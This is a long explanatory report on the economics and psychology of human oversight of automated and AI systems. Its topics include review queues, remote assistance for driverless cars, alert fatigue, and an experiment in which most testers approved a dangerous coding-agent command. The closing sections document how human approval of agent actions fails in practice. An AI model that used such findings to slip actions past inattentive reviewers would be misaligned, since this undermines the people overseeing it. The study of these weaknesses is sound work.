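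In the full model, θ depends on the queue, and the queue depends on how long reviewers spend on each draft, so Bartolucci and Vivo look for a value of θ at which the two are consistent. In one calculation, they make risky drafts more common without changing the arrival rate. The risk below which a draft goes unchecked rises from 11% to 33%, because riskier drafts need more attention and so lengthen the queue. They suggest that this is most harmful where busy periods also bring harder cases, such as at the end of a financial quarter. They caution that the effect is plausible rather than certain, because shorter checks save some time but let through more errors, which return as rework, and the balance can vary between workplaces.

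### Thresholds that move with the backlog

Instead of leaving the adjustment to reviewers, an organisation can build it into the escalation rule. Wang and Rachev analyse a system that knows, whenever a case arrives, how many cases are in the queue and whether the model is in its normal state or has drifted. They write V(q) for the expected future cost when q cases are in the queue. One more case then adds V(q + 1) − V(q), which is the shadow price of a place in the queue. The system escalates the new case if the expected cost of letting the machine's output stand is at least

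direct cost of a review + V(q + 1) − V(q)

Wang and Rachev prove that the shadow price never falls as the queue gets longer, so the threshold never falls either. For the insurer, a check costs $4 and prevents $160 of loss for each error sent to review. With a shadow price of zero, the threshold is 4/160 = 2.5%. A shadow price of $4 raises it to 5%, and $12 raises it to 10%. An engineer can compute the thresholds in advance and store them in a table, so the system only has to look up the one for the current queue length.

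Drift has two opposing effects on the escalation threshold. It makes the model's errors more likely, which is a reason to escalate more cases. But the extra cases also crowd the queue for as long as the drift lasts, so each place in it becomes more valuable, which is a reason to escalate fewer. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls if the first effect always outweighs the second, a strict condition because it has to hold even for the cases with the lowest risk scores.

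The insurer example shows why it can fail. When every real risk doubled in the earlier example, the net value of one more review slot rose from $12 to $28. The threshold on the stated risk becomes (4 + 28)/(2 × 160), or 10%, the same as before the drift. A team already working at full capacity can't review more cases, so to lower its threshold in an emergency, the insurer would have to run the team below capacity in normal times.

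Wang and Rachev also derive a limit beyond which no threshold rule helps. If management caps the expected cost of errors in unreviewed cases, reviewers must see a minimum number of cases, and that number is higher during drift. If the long-run average of that minimum exceeds what the reviewers can handle, either the queue grows without end or the expected cost exceeds the cap.

Suppose the insurer's error ceiling requires 400 checks a day in normal conditions and 900 during drift. If drift occurs on one day in ten, the average is 450 checks a day, and the team's capacity of 480 is enough. If it occurs on one day in five, the average is 500, and the insurer has to hire more reviewers, turn claims away or accept more errors.

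Within this limit, Wang and Rachev's theorem guarantees that the average queue is finite, but waits can still be long. In a ten-day spell of drift, 4,200 more claims arrive than the team can check. If reviewers take claims in order of arrival, a customer who claims at the end of the spell waits almost nine working days. After the spell, the team has only 80 spare checks a day, so it needs more than 50 working days to clear the backlog.

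The theorems assume that reviewers are always right and work at a constant speed, and Wang and Rachev leave fatigue for later work. Their simulation adds little support because it sets the joint capacity of five reviewers at 7.5 tasks a minute, although at 1.2 tasks each they can handle only 6. If Bartolucci and Vivo are right about congestion, sending more cases to reviewers during drift also shortens the check each case gets. An insurer that follows the rule should therefore measure the catch rate during drift.

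### When reviews also supply the training data

A long queue delays both decisions and the model's learning from them. Suppose a garage starts submitting ten false invoices a day to an insurer whose reviewers are two days behind. Even if the system escalates the first invoice, about twenty will have arrived before any reviewer's finding can influence the model.

Lykouris and Weng study this problem for social media posts. Their algorithm makes three decisions together: whether to keep or remove a post for now, whether to send it to reviewers, and which waiting post a free reviewer should see next. The machine's decision applies while a post is waiting, so the harm from a wrong decision continues until a reviewer gets to the post. People view a post only for a limited time, and reviewing it after that has no value. The insurer, by contrast, holds the money until a reviewer has decided, so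 the customer bears the delay.

The simpler version of the algorithm is given how harmful each type of post tends to be. It multiplies the expected harm per hour of a wrong decision by the number of hours for which people will view the post. It escalates the post if the weighted result is larger than the number of posts of the same type already waiting. For instance, suppose that leaving a type of post to the machine causes half a unit of expected harm an hour, people view such posts for 40 hours, and the weight is one. The result is 20, so the system escalates these posts as long as fewer than 20 of them are in the queue. The length of the queue replaces the shadow price, so nobody has to forecast arrivals or reviewers' working hours. A free reviewer takes a post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how hard each type is to review.

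Lykouris and Weng measure a policy's excess loss against an ideal policy that has the same reviewers. If posts stay in view four times as long, the guaranteed limit on their algorithm's excess loss doubles. The same change can quadruple the excess loss of a policy that leaves everything to the machine or sends everything to reviewers.

In the harder version, the system has to learn how harmful each type is, and it gets true answers only for the posts that reviewers see. A common approach is to assume that each uncertain type is as harmful as the evidence still allows. Lykouris and Weng show that this is not enough, because it values a review only for the post being reviewed and ignores what the system would learn about later posts. Another approach is to reserve some reviewers for labelling, but those reviewers are then unavailable for the queue when posts surge. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm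 instead puts the one post that it may escalate for learning in a separate queue, which reviewers handle first, so the label arrives quickly however long the ordinary queue is.

They also found that a separate queue for every type becomes unworkable when the types reflect detailed features of a post's content. They propose grouping posts that take about equally long to review and serving each group in order of arrival. These mathematical results, supported by simulations, assume that a reviewer always recognises a post's true harm. If reviewers made mistakes, especially when hurried, the fast queue would deliver wrong labels as quickly as correct ones.

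### Why past requests do not predict demand

In the previous section, a seventh reviewer at the insurer was worth up to $960 a day. That figure assumes that the insurer fills all of her time with further claims, which returns the team to 100% utilisation. If the insurer keeps the threshold at 10% instead, utilisation falls to 86% and the average wait falls to about three minutes. The insurer has to choose how to divide her time between checking more claims and shortening waits.

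Last year's requests for help can be a misleading guide to how many experts a manager needs, because the number of requests depends partly on the number of experts. Zhou, Zhang and Peng (2026) explain why in *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity*. They consider AI agents that work through a task in several stages, such as interpreting a bug report, editing the code and running the tests. When a test fails, the cause may lie in any stage. The system can attempt a repair itself by going back to a saved version of the work, or it can ask a human expert where the error is. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how soon an expert will be free.

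In one experiment they simulated 180 tasks of six stages, each with an error in an unknown place. The experts named the right stage 78% of the time. The stream of tasks was the same for one, two and three experts:

| Experts | Tasks that asked before the first repair | Expert time per task | Net value per task | Finished on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.2% | 0.521 | 0.568 | 87.6% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 0.906 | 0.588 | 87.6% |
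| 3 | 88.7% | 1.092 | 0.599 | 87.8% |

Each of the three experts was still 70% as busy as one expert working alone, whereas a manager who planned with the first row would expect a third. They were busier than that because they gave advice that the system had previously gone without. The advice was useful, mainly because it saved the agents from redoing good work, and this saving was more than twice the extra cost of diagnosis. But hardly any more tasks finished on time, and the net values exclude the fixed cost of employing the extra experts.

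More experts can also reduce demand for diagnoses. In a small example that Zhou and colleagues solve exactly, two tasks share an expert, and the second arrives while the first could be under repair. With one expert, it is best to request a diagnosis for the first task immediately, since the expert may be busy later. With two experts, it is safe to try a repair first and request a diagnosis only if the repair fails, which happens half the time. The expected number of diagnoses falls from 2 to 1.5. In another example, with five tasks, a second expert raises it from 3 to 5. Demand could rise at the insurer too, where a second injury specialist might receive claims that the six reviewers used to settle among themselves. A manager cannot tell from last year's figures whether to expect a rise or a fall.

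Zhou and colleagues also simulated a system that asks for help at every failure. In this simulation, choosing which failures to refer to experts mattered much more than choosing the order in which to handle them. At a load where one diagnosis per task would take 125% of the experts' time, the system that always asked finished only 37% of tasks on time, compared with 89% for the selective system. Serving the shortest or most valuable requests first roughly doubled the net value of the system that always asked, but it remained far behind the selective one. In the selective system, serving requests simply in order of arrival made no detectable difference to net value.

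Their most realistic test uses 177 software defects from 11 code repositories. For each defect, they had records of whether five AI models could repair it, with and without a diagnostic report. They added a simulated queue with two diagnostic servers and invented deadlines. Compared with fully automated repair, their method raised the share of defects repaired on time by 3.27 percentage points and the net value by 1.85%. The average gain in net value was 0.011 per defect, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.057 to a gain of 0.035, so the method may well have no benefit in other repositories. The test also provides little evidence about human experts, because an AI model wrote the reports with access to the correct repair.

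Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulated software teams in 432 scenarios and searched for the cheapest mix of developers and AI agents in each. Most of the agents need supervision, so the developers' hours limit how many a team can run. Teams with highly capable agents were typically cheaper than teams of people alone, but less capable agents brought no consistent saving. Bugs that reached customers were the largest cost. With the most capable and cheapest agents, it was best for developers to spend 88% to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs. A staffing plan based on how much code the agents write would miss most of that work. These results depend on Herbold's assumptions about bug rates, prices and skills, so a team would need its own figures before using the results to decide how many people to employ.

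### Measuring delay in a working queue

The models in this section explain how delay can arise, but their authors chose the arrival rates, costs and waiting times or derived them from those choices, so the models do not show how long people wait in any particular hospital, bank or claims office. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that field studies of AI at work have typically measured outcomes such as tasks completed per hour or average handling time, rather than waiting time. One review they cite reports productivity gains of 15% to 30% in field experiments. In the specialist's example, such a study would correctly report that human time per claim had fallen by 30% but would miss the longer wait.

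To test the variance wedge, an organisation needs to know when each case arrived, when somebody started on it, how many minutes people spent on it, and which original case any later repair belongs to. Repairs are the hardest to measure. If 3% of claims come back, a sample of 100 claims contains only three of them on average, and about one sample in twenty contains none. An insurer that measured the specialist's first few days with AI drafts could easily find no rework, particularly if customers take weeks to complain. It would then estimate her average wait at one minute instead of the true 34.

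Monthly averages also hide periods of overload. Lykouris and Weng note that the numbers of incoming posts and available reviewers both fluctuate considerably in practice. A team with a monthly utilisation of 80% may spend its mornings at 110% and its afternoons at 50%, with most of its customers waiting in the morning queue. The insurer should therefore record and compare waits and catch rates by the hour. If the catch rate drops whenever the queue is long, reviewers are already rationing their checks, and a rule that escalates fewer claims at those times would at least make the rationing explicit.

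## Supervision when there are only seconds to act

An insurance claim can wait in a queue because no money moves in the meantime, but a car on the road keeps moving. At 108 kilometres an hour (30 metres a second), it covers 90 metres in three seconds. Once the driver brakes hard, it needs roughly another 64 metres to stop on a dry road.

Several things have to happen before a person's response takes effect. The table divides up an invented response by a remote assistant, someone who helps driverless cars from an operations centre:

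| Step | What happens | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The car's software recognises a problem | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Transmission | Pictures reach the assistant and the answer travels back | 0.3 s | 9 m |
| Regaining awareness | The assistant works out what is around the car | 2.5 s | 75 m |
| Decision | The assistant chooses an answer | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| Action | The assistant enters it and the car responds | 0.7 s | 21 m |

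A remote assistant takes five seconds to respond, during which the car travels 150 metres. Half of that time is spent regaining awareness of the situation, and a network with no delay would save only nine metres. A driver in the car doesn't depend on a network connection, and one who has been watching the road already knows most of what the assistant has to work out. But if the software doesn't detect the problem, the response starts only when a person notices it.

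### How quickly drivers take back control

Takeover time is how long a driver needs to take back control from an automated car after a warning or a critical event. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared average takeover times from 129 studies. The cars in these studies had at least Level 2 automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road.

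Average takeover times varied widely. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the warning used sound or vibration. Drivers who were holding a device or doing a visual task, such as reading, took longer. Age had no consistent effect.

Conditions with longer average takeover times also had a wider spread, so a designer who plans for the average will give many drivers too little time. Suppose takeover times average three seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and a long tail of slow responses (a lognormal distribution). If the car gives three seconds' warning, about four drivers in ten will not yet be in control when it ends. One in twenty will need more than 5.8 seconds, during which the car travels 175 metres at the speed above, and one in a hundred will need more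 than eight seconds.

Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers can be much slower than the averages they collected, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Their analysis also covers only how soon drivers took over, not how well they drove afterwards, and a driver who takes the wheel within a second may still steer into the next lane.

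Later reviews show that these figures depend partly on the test conditions. Drivers take longer when the warning comes earlier, because they are under less pressure, so a measured time partly reflects how much time they thought they had. Simple experiments in basic simulators, with no second task for the driver, also produce shorter takeover times and fewer crashes. A driver who has to take over for the first time on a real road, after months of uneventful trips, will probably be slower than a volunteer who has just practised.

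### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if the software failed.

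According to Smart Cities Dive, the investigators found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or "other", so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. In the invented distribution above, 94% of drivers would take over within 5.6 seconds but only 4% within 1.2 seconds, and those 4% would still need time to brake.

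The operator would have had to spot Herzberg on her own to use the full 5.6 seconds, but she was watching a video on a mobile device (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. She had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, so a long shift cannot explain the lapse.

Uber had also made her attention more important. Volvo's own emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving, and less than five months before the crash Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Uber told investigators that its later software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, better detection would have gained at least 2.8 seconds over the original system, without help from the operator.

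### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote driving, a person outside the car steers, brakes and accelerates. In remote assistance, the person supplies information or suggests a path, and the car's software decides whether and how to use it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. If no assistant answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

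In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies, including Aurora and Motional. Motional's reply describes a car that stops in a congested pick-up area and sends its proposed plan to a remote assistant. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past the blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again before it moves.

Some companies keep limited remote control in reserve. Tesla says its operators may take control of a car as a last resort, only when it is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but told Markey it had never used the tool outside training.

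The replies and later correspondence, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares, give these transmission delays in one direction:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | none |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | none |
| Nuro | 200 ms | none |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | none |
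| Zoox | not given in the report | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | none | none |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car moving at 30 metres a second would be nine metres ahead of where its remote driver sees it. More delay is tolerable when the remote worker only gives advice, if the car stops first or checks that the advice still fits. The office treats the differences between companies as a serious risk, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

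The human part of the response probably takes longer, and the companies disclose less about it. Waymo says only that an average answer takes "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the assistant's own time. It also says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. The average doesn't show how long the slowest answers take, and those matter most for a car stopped in traffic.

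All seven companies refused to say how often assistants intervene. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey mentioned in its questions to them a 2021 press report in which an anonymous former Waymo operator said he intervened about 30 times a day, but that is one person's account of a much older system. Motional says that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but these percentages don't show how many interactions there were.

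The companies also say that their cars would reject dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that, after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information, passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car's independent check failed at least once. It may work well when the sensors can see an obstacle and less well when the assistant misreads a traffic rule, but one incident is too little evidence to tell.

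### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one operator can handle the fan-out. They estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get it going again:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a hospital's delivery robots each run for ten minutes and then need 30 seconds of help. While one robot runs unattended, the operator has time to help 20 others, so the fan-out is 600/30 + 1 = 21.

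This works only if the requests arrive one after another at perfect intervals. If running and helping times vary randomly and independently, a standard queueing model gives these results:

| Robots | Operator's time in use | Requests that have to wait | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 19% | 7 seconds |
| 10 | 46% | 42% | 19 seconds |
| 15 | 67% | 63% | 42 seconds |
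| 21 | 87% | 84% | 95 seconds |

If the hospital wants at least four requests in five to get immediate help, one operator can look after only five robots. A 95-second wait may not matter when a robot is carrying clean laundry, but it does if the robot is blocking a corridor.

Waymo said it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles for each assistant. The fleet has since grown, so this ratio may be out of date. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports a recall of about 4,500 vehicles in November.

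The February ratio is weak evidence of how often the cars ask for help. A commentary on Human Progress takes it as evidence that they handle the vast majority of situations without human input, which may well be true. But if a request took 30 seconds, 70 assistants working without a pause could answer 8,400 an hour. Waymo's fleet was driving about four million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour, so that would be about one answer for every three miles. The real rate is probably much lower, because a team that busy would keep many cars waiting.

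Sharing a pool of assistants, as Waymo does, helps when requests coincide by chance, but much less when one event causes many of them. If a broken lift stops all 21 hospital robots at once, the last robot waits ten minutes for help.

Waymo met this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some answers. If 1,000 cars had each needed a 30-second answer at the same moment, 70 assistants would have taken about seven minutes to reach the last one.

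Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer during the peak of the power outage, and more than 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the outage.

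A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants may then have to free particular cars first, so they can't handle each request separately.

More assistants would have helped, but a company would need to pay them to be idle on ordinary days. Waymo instead gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. It also told the city that it had created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can take robotaxis out of service, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre. Taking cars out of service early reduces the number of requests before a backlog forms.

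### What the machine does while nobody answers

The people who design a system have to decide what it does while it waits for an answer. There are four common defaults:

| Default | Example | Cost of a late answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stop safely | A driverless truck pulls off the freeway | The stopped vehicle may block others |
| Hold the action | A coding agent waits before it deletes data | The work stands still |
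| Proceed reversibly | A coding agent edits a copy of the files | Someone may have to undo more work |
| Act, with review afterwards | A bank approves a card payment | The first loss has already happened |

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles are generally programmed to stop and ask for help when uncertain. This default is reasonable for a single car but can be dangerous when hundreds of cars follow it on the same streets. Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

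Stopping also depends on the car recognising that it should stop. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November after they repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides everywhere. Infobae reports that 11 vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes since the start of October. An assistant can keep a car out of a closed lane only if the car requests help before entering it.

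Holding an action makes sense when the wait costs less than the loss that a review would prevent. If h is the cost of each minute's delay, t the wait in minutes, and r, L and k are the error risk, the loss and the catch rate as before, the condition is

h × t < r × L × k

This leaves out the reviewer's time. For the car door claim, the right-hand side is the $4.80 from the earlier example. If each day's delay costs the insurer $1 in phone calls and annoyance, the claim can wait almost five days. For a $60 card payment with a 0.5% risk of fraud and the same catch rate, a review would prevent an expected loss of only $0.24. If a shopper's delay at the till costs $1 a minute, the bank can wait 14 seconds, which is too short for an analyst to open the case and understand it.

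Banks therefore leave the immediate decision on an ordinary card payment to software, and analysts review suspicious payments afterwards. This review cannot stop the first fraudulent purchase, but it can stop later ones, and it stops more of them the sooner it happens. Suppose a thief makes ten $150 purchases with a stolen card, one every 20 minutes. An analyst who blocks the card half an hour after the first purchase prevents eight of them, worth $1,200. If she blocks it after an hour and a half, she prevents five, worth $750.

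When a payment is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly fraudulent, the bank can ask the cardholder to confirm it with a code on her phone. She already knows whether she is making the purchase, so she can answer in seconds. This check fails if a thief has her phone or persuades her to read the code aloud. It also doesn't stop a payment she willingly makes to a swindler. If he withdraws the money at once, an analyst who spots the fraud an hour later may be unable to recover it.

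## How human attention is spent and why it fails

The reviewer may overlook the error even when she has enough time to review the case, and each case takes more of her day than the minutes she spends reading it. The insurer's staffing plan doesn't account for either problem.

### The full cost of a review

The insurer's six minutes cover reading a claim and deciding on it. Suppose a reviewer also needs two minutes to look up the customer's earlier claims, and two more to return to the letter or phone call she had put aside. A check then takes ten minutes and costs $6.67 instead of $4. The six reviewers can do 288 checks a day instead of 480, and the basic escalation threshold rises from 2.5% to 4.2%, so the car door claim no longer qualifies for review.

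The extra time matters more when the decisions are short. A programmer might receive 20 approval requests a day from a coding agent while she works on something else. Each request takes her 15 seconds to read, 45 seconds to recall what the agent was doing, and two minutes to get back into her own work. The requests take an hour of her day, and she spends only five minutes of it reading. A log of the time between each request and her answer would show 20 minutes, because it would leave out the time she takes to get back into her own work.

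Measured figures are scarce, but the AI company Anthropic published some about its own staff in October 2026. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produce. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked.

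Employees have responded with what the study calls meta-work, such as building tools that show what the agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, meta-work rose from 10% of employees' interactive agent sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These are shares of sessions, so they don't measure hours spent on meta-work.

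Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that the study also found agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. If so, an agent works for 12 minutes of an hour-long session, and doubling its speed would shorten the session by only six minutes. However, Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer*, objects that this waiting time includes hours when the person has gone home for the night, and that one company's internal data are too little evidence for a general rule. Anthropic also uses agents much more heavily than most employers, so its figures may show what others will face later rather than now.

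Studies of time savings can easily leave out the work of configuring agents and managing their sessions. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) calls this work "agent overhead" and excludes it when estimating how long a task would take without AI, because it would not exist in that case. A fair comparison must include it in the time people spend with AI.

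### Vigilance over a long watch

Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing occasional signals while watching continuously. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours. The pointer moved in equal steps but occasionally made a double step, which the volunteers had to report. They missed roughly one double step in six during the first half hour and one in four after that.

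Signals in such experiments are brief, so a person who looks away at the wrong moment misses them. Much the same is true of the operator of a self-driving test car or a guard watching security cameras. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with screening, where a radiologist examines an image that stays in view until she moves on to the next one. An insurance claim also stays on the screen, so a reviewer can lose focus for a moment without missing anything.

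A claims reviewer may still become less careful as the day goes on, but Mackworth's figures don't show by how much. To measure this, the insurer would have to compare catch rates early and late in a shift, with a similar mix of claims and a similar queue length, since reviewers also cut checks short when many people are waiting.

### Rare problems are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have just started work, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of search images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Some real targets are even rarer, such as the three or four cancers that breast screening finds per 1,000 women in North America.

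Signal detection theory separates two possible causes. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a searcher can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, c, is how much evidence she requires before she reports a target. In the standard version of the theory,

share of targets reported = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of false alarms = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take an invented baggage screener with a d′ of 3, who checks 1,000 bags of which ten contain a weapon:

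| | Criterion of 0 | Criterion of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weapons missed | 7% | 31% |
| Weapons missed | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Harmless bags stopped | 66 | 6 |
| All errors | 67 | 9 |

A stricter criterion alone can produce a rise in misses like the one Wolfe found. It also reduces the total number of errors, so it would be sensible if all errors mattered equally. But if a missed weapon is a hundred times as bad as a needless search, errors do more than twice as much harm under the stricter criterion as under the looser one.

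*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity hardly differed. Professional screeners and radiologists showed no reliable advantage over novices. People may also stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-movement research which found that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

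The average shift probably overstates what most workplaces would see. It was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right, because they were repeatedly told that there had been nothing to find. Smaller studies also reported more extreme shifts, which can indicate that weaker results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

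Without feedback, the effect can reverse. In some classification experiments, people began to count milder examples as targets when targets became rare. The insurer's reviewers seldom learn soon after a decision whether it was right. If they see few false invoices, they might overlook the next one or start to treat untidy but honest invoices as suspicious. Experiments with images cannot show which is more likely for claims.

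An escalation rule that works well offers some protection against missed errors, because it makes errors more common among the cases people review. In the insurer's queue of 480 claims, 96 recommendations (one in five) are wrong, compared with 1.2% among claims below the threshold. If reviewers catch 80% of errors in the queue but only 60% in random checks of the remaining claims, those checks will show an error rate of 0.7% instead of 1.2%. The insurer would then trust the model's confident recommendations more than it should.

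### The arithmetic of alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to warnings or approval requests after many have needed no action. Unlike a searcher affected by the prevalence effect, who still examines the image, a nurse or analyst with alert fatigue may dismiss a warning without opening the case. A better display of the evidence would not help when that happens.

The invented detector from the first section flags 90% of real problems and wrongly flags 5% of the other cases. If only one case in 1,000 has a real problem, instead of the earlier 2%, it flags nine of the ten real problems among 10,000 cases and about 500 cases without one. Writing p for the share of real problems, s for the share of them that the detector flags and f for the false-positive rate, the number of alerts for each true one is

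1 + f(1 − p)/(sp)

This comes to about 56. Someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 98% of the time. The formula also shows which improvements to the detector would help most:

| Change | Alerts for each true one |
|---|---|
| None | 56 |
| The detector flags every real problem | 51 |
| The false-positive rate falls from 5% to 2.5% | 29 |
| The detector runs only where one case in 100 has a problem | 6.5 |

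Making the detector more sensitive barely helps. Running it on a group of cases where problems are more common helps much more, but somebody then has to decide which cases to leave out.

Computer security has an extreme version of this problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were related to real attacks. An analyst who spent one minute on each alert would need 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work, to find one attack.

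Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming for the ones marked severe, and relying on the software's severity scores. Each habit saves time but makes it easier for an attacker to go unnoticed. Analysts' judgement may also worsen under a stream of false alarms, but the evidence comes largely from their own accounts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Sepsis warnings in hospitals

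Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes a validation published in 2021, in which the model, at the usual alert threshold, flagged only 33% of the admitted patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

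Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. For a fair comparison, they set each model's threshold so that it flagged 60% of sepsis cases:

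| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |
| Flagged patients for each one with sepsis | 7–14 | 4–8 |

The new version roughly halves the number of patients staff must examine for each real case. But its threshold does not transfer between hospitals. A threshold of 14 flagged 60% of cases at the University of Michigan, while the equivalent threshold at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta was 37.

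Staff may face many more alerts than there are flagged patients, because the model recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes and a patient whose risk stays high can trigger alerts all day. Wong and colleagues also counted each score separately, and treated a high score as correct only if sepsis began within four hours. By that measure, staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores for each correct one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar gap in another patient population, where 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis but only about 4% of individual alerts were correct.

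The second study describes this level as probably unsustainable in routine care. Neither study measured how nurses and doctors responded to the alerts, so both show the burden that can cause alert fatigue rather than the fatigue itself. Some alerts could still be useful. When the model was right, its first alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, across the four health systems, before clinicians ordered a test or treatment that suggested they had recognised sepsis.

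### Permission requests in a coding tool

Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, test people's responses more directly. The agent can ask the programmer for permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company published the data in August to support replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly.

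The approval rate proves little by itself. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected nothing else would approve 99.9%.

Anthropic's experiment provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research firm for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

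The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A programmer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this could have made them more careful than usual.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with alert fatigue, but other explanations fit too. Testers who had answered 50 requests may have missed the dangerous command because they had been working longer, or because it was rare, one among 50 safe ones. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue within the session cannot explain why five in six testers approved the dangerous command when it came early. They may have brought the habit of approving requests from earlier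 work, or they may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

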